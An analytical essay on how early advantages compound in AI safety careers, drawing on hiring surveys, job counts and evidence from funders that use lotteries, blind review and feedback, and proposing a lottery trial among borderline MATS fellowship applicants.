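MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Interviewees said that organisations hired only people who needed little supervision, because they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. The strongest signal in hiring was having worked with the candidate directly, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

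Conditions in AI safety are close to ideal for early advantages to compound, because a person needs supervised work in the field to get a reference that counts, and supervisors are scarce. But a mentor's calibrated opinion is evidence of ability, so a fellow who gets a job through a reference may deserve it. The harm is mostly to people who would have earned an equally good reference but never had a mentor.

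MATS runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships are a good way to assess people, and it chose whom to interview. But several of the organisations it interviewed thought three-month projects were too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is more encouraging. Several of the 38 respondents, who run AI safety organisations, said that outside technical research, someone talented or with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a fellowship or a BlueDot course to be ready for a job. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. A newcomer with one of those profiles competes with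 fewer people, so an early rejection should matter less.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar findings. Employers wanted people who could immediately run a project on their own, and would accept a strong record in another field instead of years in AI safety. They also wanted evidence that candidates cared about AI risk, ideally from their past career choices. BlueDot recommends its own course as such evidence, so its claim that employers value the course needs independent support.

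Advertised jobs fit the more pessimistic account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four jobs) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and most of the other titles gave no sign of seniority. Only 11 of the jobs stated a minimum level of experience, and the median was four years.

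AI may be making this worse for juniors. MATS's interviewees said that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. The interviewees also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. If they are right, a first job will be harder to get, and whatever helps someone get one will matter more.

### Whether growth is fast enough

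Growth in a field should weaken compounding, since past winners can't fill every new place. By one count, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 people in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical work. The count leaves out many academics and people at organisations that don't call their work AI safety, so the true number is probably higher. The technical side has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, a rate that would double it in a little under four years.

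Training has grown much faster. *Talent Constraints* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice that count of the whole field. MATS, with about 120 fellows in each of three cohorts, would account for only about 360 of them.

The number of jobs is harder to estimate. Growth of 21% on 600 technical workers would add only about 130 posts a year. *Talent Constraints* (Weronika, 2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs that 540 organisations advertised on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026. About 43% needed research skills, or roughly 520 a year. At that rate, there would be four or five new fellows for every research job advertised.

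That ratio is very rough. Many jobs never appear on the board, one advertisement can lead to several hires, and there may be more jobs in 2026 than the three-year average. Many fellows are also students or already have a job. But the true ratio would have to be several times lower for jobs to be easy to get, and the shortage of senior supervisors makes it difficult for employers to add junior jobs.

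Growth probably helps most at the fellowship stage, and only if places grow faster than applications, which is unclear. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, but one rough guess is that acceptance rates across the programmes have stayed about the same for two years because applications have grown too. The Future Impact Group's programme was fairly open to beginners in 2023 and now accepts fewer than 2% of applicants.

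By one count, only about seven fellowships serve people who don't want to be researchers, with around 300 fellows in 2026. Employers report that advertisements for non-research jobs attract hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer from people who meet the basic requirements. This shortage should help outsiders, but *Talent Constraints* suggests that personal connections are the most promising way in for people without a fellowship.

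### Experienced outsiders and public work

Someone with fifteen years in government or technology already has a record, so they probably need an early win in AI safety less than a student does. This is true only if employers can interpret that record.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals who had tried to enter the field and seven with people who hire or place them. Three organisations had difficulty judging credentials from outside. Five of the seven interviewees on the hiring side described screening for values in ways that rewarded familiarity with the community, such as by considering which events people had attended and what vocabulary they used. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 professionals had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable.

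This sample is small and probably overrepresents frustrated people, because most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject. Even so, people involved in hiring described the same problem. Some positions stayed open for months despite hundreds of applications, and one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to advance.

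Publishing work is the best way to make up for a missing reference. Barnes's respondents strongly advised it, and the same advice is among the most common in rejection letters from more than twenty programmes. Selectors can also check code and experiments for themselves. For example, Anthropic publishes its fellows' projects, including one in which a model picked up a preference for owls from number sequences that another model had generated. Anyone with the right skills can judge whether that experiment was well designed, whoever ran it.

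Examining applicants' work takes time. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. One interviewee reported that a CV might get only 30 seconds, and a separate article gives a figure of about five minutes per candidate. At five minutes each, 670 applications take about 56 hours, while spending half an hour on each person's code or writing would take 335 hours. Selectors will therefore usually sort applicants quickly before examining their work, and a familiar name or programme is easiest to use in that first sort.

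AI-written applications make that first sort harder. Recruiters described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. If selectors trust written applications less, they may rely more on people they know. Work trials are a better answer. At one organisation, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in them, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

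### The balance for a newcomer without contacts

For a junior technical researcher with no contacts, early success seems likely to compound more in AI safety than in an established field. New fellowships make a first success easier to get, but they have also produced far more graduates than there are junior jobs, and employers choose among them largely by asking people they trust. A fellowship with a well-regarded mentor may therefore help this researcher more than a similar award would help a young scientist who already has a doctoral adviser and a recognised discipline.

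The balance is closer for someone with a strong record elsewhere, particularly in policy or operations, where good candidates are scarcer. It may even reverse if the employer sets a work test early.

The direction of the effect is more likely than not to be right for a first job, but nobody has measured its size, and it could be small. The employer surveys are also less independent than they look. The field has so few organisations that MATS, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot may well have spoken to some of the same people. *Talent Constraints*, written by someone who had been in AI safety for only four months, warns that much of the published information comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving.

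## Lotteries, blind review and second chances

Selectors can change how much an early win matters by drawing lots between closely ranked applicants, hiding names from reviewers, or helping people apply again after a rejection. Some funders that introduced lotteries got more applicants and chose more varied winners, but nobody has shown that the research got better or worse. Most of this evidence compares a funder before and after a change, which is weaker than comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off. The evidence from AI safety is descriptive, and no fellowship in the field seems to have published a trial of any of these methods.

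### What a partial lottery changes

In the usual partial lottery, reviewers sort applications into three groups. The funder supports the best, rejects the weakest and draws lots for the middle. Some funders skip the top group and draw lots among everyone who meets a quality threshold.

A lottery among applicants of similar merit stops a familiar name or an earlier award from tipping a close decision. Winners still get the same head start from the money, the mentor and the extra line on their CV, but they are openly chosen by chance.

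Gross and Bergstrom (2019) argue for lotteries on different grounds in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. In their model, scientists decide how much work to put into a proposal. Good ideas are easier to turn into strong proposals, so this work helps the funder find them, but it takes time away from research. In a lottery, more people qualify and qualifying is worth less, so each applicant puts in less work.

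Their example numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data. In the example, the best idea is worth 1 and the worst 0.25, and writing a proposal recovers a third of its cost by sharpening the idea. If reviewers judge perfectly and the funder can afford 15% of the projects, their formulas give these results:

| | Fund the top 15% | Draw lots among the top 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a funded project | 0.81 | 0.66 |
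| Research lost to writing, per funded project | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain to science | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Net gain if winning also brings prestige worth 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

The lottery funds weaker projects than the competition but still does more for science overall. The most important case for cumulative advantage is when winning one award helps with the next. People will then work harder on an application than the project itself justifies, and the competition can do science more harm than good.

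The argument is weaker for fellowships, which have shorter applications. If the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 spent five hours each, together they spent about 87 hours per offer, or two weeks of work for each twelve-week place.

### The information that lotteries throw away

A lottery discards some of what reviewers learned from reading the applications. Critics at a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference said that scientific quality must always be the main criterion and that funders otherwise risk becoming arbitrary. The better reviewers can distinguish between the applications that enter the draw, the more useful information the lottery discards.

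Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, measured reviewer agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. It was 0.82 to 0.85 across all proposals for ordinary project grants, but only 0.31 to 0.50 among the middle-ranked proposals for a junior fellowship. Reviewers agree easily about very good and very bad proposals, so a lottery confined to the middle discards much less of the information in their scores than one covering everybody.

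Even in the middle, the scores contain some information. If those figures describe single panel members, as they seem to, averaging 14 members with a correlation of 0.4 gives a score with a reliability of about 0.9, so another 14 people like them would probably produce a similar ranking. But real panels may differ more than that. Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same proposals, and their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging the outside reviewers' scores gave the same figure, so the panels' discussions had not made the results more consistent.

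Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cites several studies in which review scores predicted later citations poorly, though such studies often lack results for rejected work.

Heyard and colleagues propose drawing lots only when the uncertainty about a proposal's rank overlaps the funding line. They applied this to 79 middle-ranked fellowship proposals in five panels. Three panels needed no lottery, and the other two would have drawn lots among eight proposals for four places. For the uncertainty, they used a 50% interval, which they call a political choice to keep the lottery groups small. A wider interval would have put more proposals into the draw.

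In the usual design, a small change in one review can also sharply change the chances of applicants at the edges of the middle group. Suppose two applicants are in a draw for one award, each with a 50% chance. If one reviewer gives a third applicant an extra point, that person may join the draw, leaving all three with a 33% chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found that changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 in data from two computer science conferences and the Swiss funder. The paper suggests making the chance rise steadily with the score. In its example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. This keeps more of the reviewers' information, so it partly answers the critics.

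### Results from funders that draw lots

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants partly by lottery since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass its quality threshold and enter the draw, so this lottery uses much less of the reviewers' information than the Swiss design. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

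Most of that change seems to have come from who applied. The same group's share of applications also rose six points, from 13% to 19%. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) used the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships as a comparison and estimated that the switch added about 500 applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. So the lottery may have done more to persuade people that applying was worthwhile than to correct biased decisions.

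Unless the Academy also added grants, a 70% rise in applicants cut the average applicant's chance of getting one by about two-fifths. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to see what research the grants lead to.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, compared lottery winners with a jury's choices. From 2017, in each round of "Experiment!", a programme for risky ideas, a jury chose its 15 to 20 favourite proposals. The Foundation then drew the same number again by lottery from all the eligible proposals. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. The share of grants going to women rose from one in six to one in four, which matched their share of applicants. The Foundation attributes this to the lottery helping early-career researchers, more of whom are women.

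The equal publication rates are encouraging, but the programme funded only 183 projects between 2013 and 2021, and some of those came before the lottery. Even if each group had about 90 projects, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points. Whether a project published anything is also a crude measure for a programme meant to find a few unusual successes.

Lottery winners don't seem to have lost much status. A professor in the last round said his university treated the money like any other grant. Dagmar Simon, who co-wrote the evaluation, thought the main reason was the Foundation's high reputation and that people would probably have seen a smaller funder's lottery differently.

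The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses lots only as a tie-breaker. After a pilot with the junior fellowship, it allowed them in all its programmes from 2021. SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* gives an early example in which 9 of 278 proposals went into a draw. The SNSF films the draw and tells applicants if lots decided their case, so those who lose the draw learn that their proposal was very good.

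Another German foundation draws lots before any review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied its Freiraum programme, which received 6,033 short expressions of interest in 2024. The foundation drew 500 applicants by lot, asked them for full proposals and funded 152. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this took 68% less working time than reviewing full proposals from everyone who would have sent one. Women received 47% of the grants, up from 38% in 2022, but the 2022 awards had gone through a first-come, first-served stage, so the comparison doesn't show how the lottery differs from ordinary review. The rise could also be due to chance.

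A first-stage lottery suits fellowships badly. One such lottery gave each eligible applicant, however good, less than a 9% chance that anyone would read a full proposal from them. A fellowship can screen short applications with little effort, so it gains less by discarding most of them unread.

Lotteries also let researchers measure the effect of an award. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compares the output of winners and losers in a lottery that New Zealand's health research funder began in 2013. The study followed only 88 researchers, for an average of 3.8 years, too small a sample to detect anything but a large effect.

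### MATS's move to central, partly blind review

Hiding names and affiliations is meant to reduce the extra credit that reviewers give to people they recognise, which experiments suggest can be large. MATS moved some way towards this for summer 2026, when it scored all applicants centrally before the streams chose, in a process that its unsigned selection analysis calls "partially-blinded". Streams had previously reviewed their own applicants, with some central review in the cohort just before.

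A central score also makes applicants less dependent on which mentor reads their application. But one mistaken score can now shut someone out of every stream, whereas separate readings gave them several chances.

The available records mostly compare men and women. The MATS analysis *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* counts how many applicants met the mentors' standard, using a substitute measure for two of the earlier cohorts.

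| Applicants who met the mentors' standard | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Three cohorts before summer 2026, combined | 8.1% (118 of 1,458) | 8.4% (47 of 559) |
| Summer 2026, with central review | 8.3% (76 of 918) | 7.0% (30 of 430) |

The gap in 2026 is well within what chance would produce. Women's share of the applicants whose gender MATS recorded also rose from 24% to 31% over the four cohorts, but that trend began before the new process.

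These figures are of little use for studying the Matthew effect, because the advantages that matter most here are contacts and pedigree. It would be more useful to know whether the share of fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation fell after the change, but MATS doesn't seem to have published this. The education figures don't help either. In *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with doctorates falls from 28% to 8% in summer 2026, but that cohort's shares add up to only 75%, so MATS may have recorded education differently.

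Blinding was limited, and the scoring still favoured experience close to a stream's work. MATS's selection analysis recommends telling streams in future which referees work in AI safety. That would increase the advantage of having a contact, even though the same set of analyses found that such referees added little to predictions of how fellows did, given the rest of the application.

Mentors' ratings give a baseline for judging the new process. In the four cohorts before summer 2026, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and mentors rated about 25% to 35% of fellows as high quality. The last of these cohorts was partly selected by central review, with no visible jump in ratings. The analysis concludes that the quality of fellows depends more on who applies than on how MATS chooses them. That is plausible, but mentors may also grade fellows against others they have seen,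 which would keep the average the same even if fellows improved. The analysis dates from May 2026, before mentors had rated the summer fellows.

### Second chances after a rejection

Rejected applicants apply again less often than winners do, and at the six funders in the replication this difference could explain the whole effect near the funding cutoff. Funders could reduce this difference by helping promising people reapply, for example by telling near-miss applicants how close they came, giving them detailed feedback, pairing them with a mentor, or fast-tracking their next application.

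Canada's health research funder goes further by giving bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants whose proposals were rejected, which support them while they strengthen those proposals. In the replication, the Matthew effect was less evident there than at other funders. The bridge grants may be part of the reason, but no study has separated their effect from other differences between funders.

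The easiest step for a fellowship is to send borderline applicants a letter saying they were close. MATS already encourages everyone to reapply, but applicants can't tell from that how close they were. Spending half an hour on written feedback for each of the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would take about 32 hours, while spending ten minutes on each of the 2,203 applicants would take about 367 hours.

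The gain from invitations alone would probably be small. Suppose a programme rejects 30 borderline applicants, and a personal invitation raises the share who reapply from 40% to 60%. Six more people apply, and if a quarter of them get in, the programme gains one or two fellows. Invitations should go only to people with a realistic chance, since each application takes hours. Bridge grants could also keep people in the field, but they cost far more. Giving $5,000 each to 30 people would cost $150,000, about as much as the stipends for eight MATS fellows.

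MATS could learn whether reapplying helps by recording how far each returning applicant got the previous time, as its selection analysis recommends. If applicants who narrowly missed a place and were invited to reapply went on to do better than similar applicants who were not invited, the invitation would be the likely cause, especially if MATS had chosen whom to invite at random.

### A lottery for borderline fellowship applicants

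The field could measure what a fellowship does for people by drawing lots among applicants near the selection line. In summer 2026, for example, MATS could have made 96 of its 126 offers as usual and put the next 60 people, half of them from its waiting list, into a draw for the other 30 places. Fellows have to suit a particular mentor, so it would make sense to draw lots within streams, among people the same mentor would accept.

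A year later, MATS would compare the shares of lottery winners and losers working in AI safety. The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. Such tests are usually designed to have a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Share working in AI safety after a year (losers, winners) | People needed in each group | Cohorts, with 60 in each draw |
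|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60% | about 97 | 4 |
| 43.5%, 56.5% | about 230 | 8 |
| 45%, 55% | about 390 | 13 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With three cohorts a year, MATS could finish the lottery draws needed to detect a 20-point effect in under a year and a half, while a 10-point effect would take more than four years.

The middle row shows what happens when people find places elsewhere. Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of working in the field by 20 points, but 10% of the lottery's winners turn their place down and 25% of the losers get an equally good fellowship from another programme. Then 90% of the winners and 25% of the losers have a fellowship, and the measured difference falls to 13 points. MATS should still compare everyone by their result in the draw, because people who turn down a place or find another one may differ from the rest.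 The 13 points are the effect of a MATS offer when people also have other options. Dividing by 0.65, the gap between the two groups in the share who had a fellowship, gives the 20-point effect of having one.

Losing track of people is a bigger problem. If MATS lost a fifth of each group, it would need to start with about 121 people per group instead of 97. The result could also be badly wrong if MATS lost track of more losers than winners. This could happen because losers have less reason to answer a survey, and people who left the field are the hardest to find. MATS could reduce the problem by asking everyone before the draw for permission to follow up, and by searching public records for both groups in the same way.

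The main ethical objection is that some people would lose a place they would otherwise have had. On average, about 15 of the 30 people who would normally have got the last offers would lose them to people from the waiting list. The number of fellows stays the same, so the lottery is defensible only if the selectors can't reliably tell the two groups apart. If a mentor is confident that one applicant is better, that applicant shouldn't be in the draw. Applicants should also know in advance that a lottery may decide who gets a place, as they do at the Swiss funder.

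Telling losers that chance decided would be fair to them, but it might discourage them less than an ordinary rejection would. The trial could then understate the harm ordinary rejections do.

The same draw could test whether lotteries waste information. Mentors would rank the borderline applicants and seal the rankings before the draw. If the fellows they had ranked higher went on to do better work, the rankings contained useful information that the lottery left out. This would be easier than a direct trial of lotteries against panels. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) estimates that such a trial would need 1,320 applications to a large British health research programme and take about 7.3 years just to award the grants, because only funded projects count towards the result.

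Stafford and colleagues also describe "shadow experiments", in which a funder decides as usual and calculates who would probably have won a lottery. A fellowship could do this with its existing records and see, for example, how many more people without an AI safety referee would have got in. It couldn't tell from this how well those people would have done.

They also recommend that funders run trials together. If MATS and three other fellowships each put 60 borderline applicants into a draw in the same season, the four programmes could detect a 20-point effect after one round. They could also see which applicants who lost one draw had found a place in another of the programmes.
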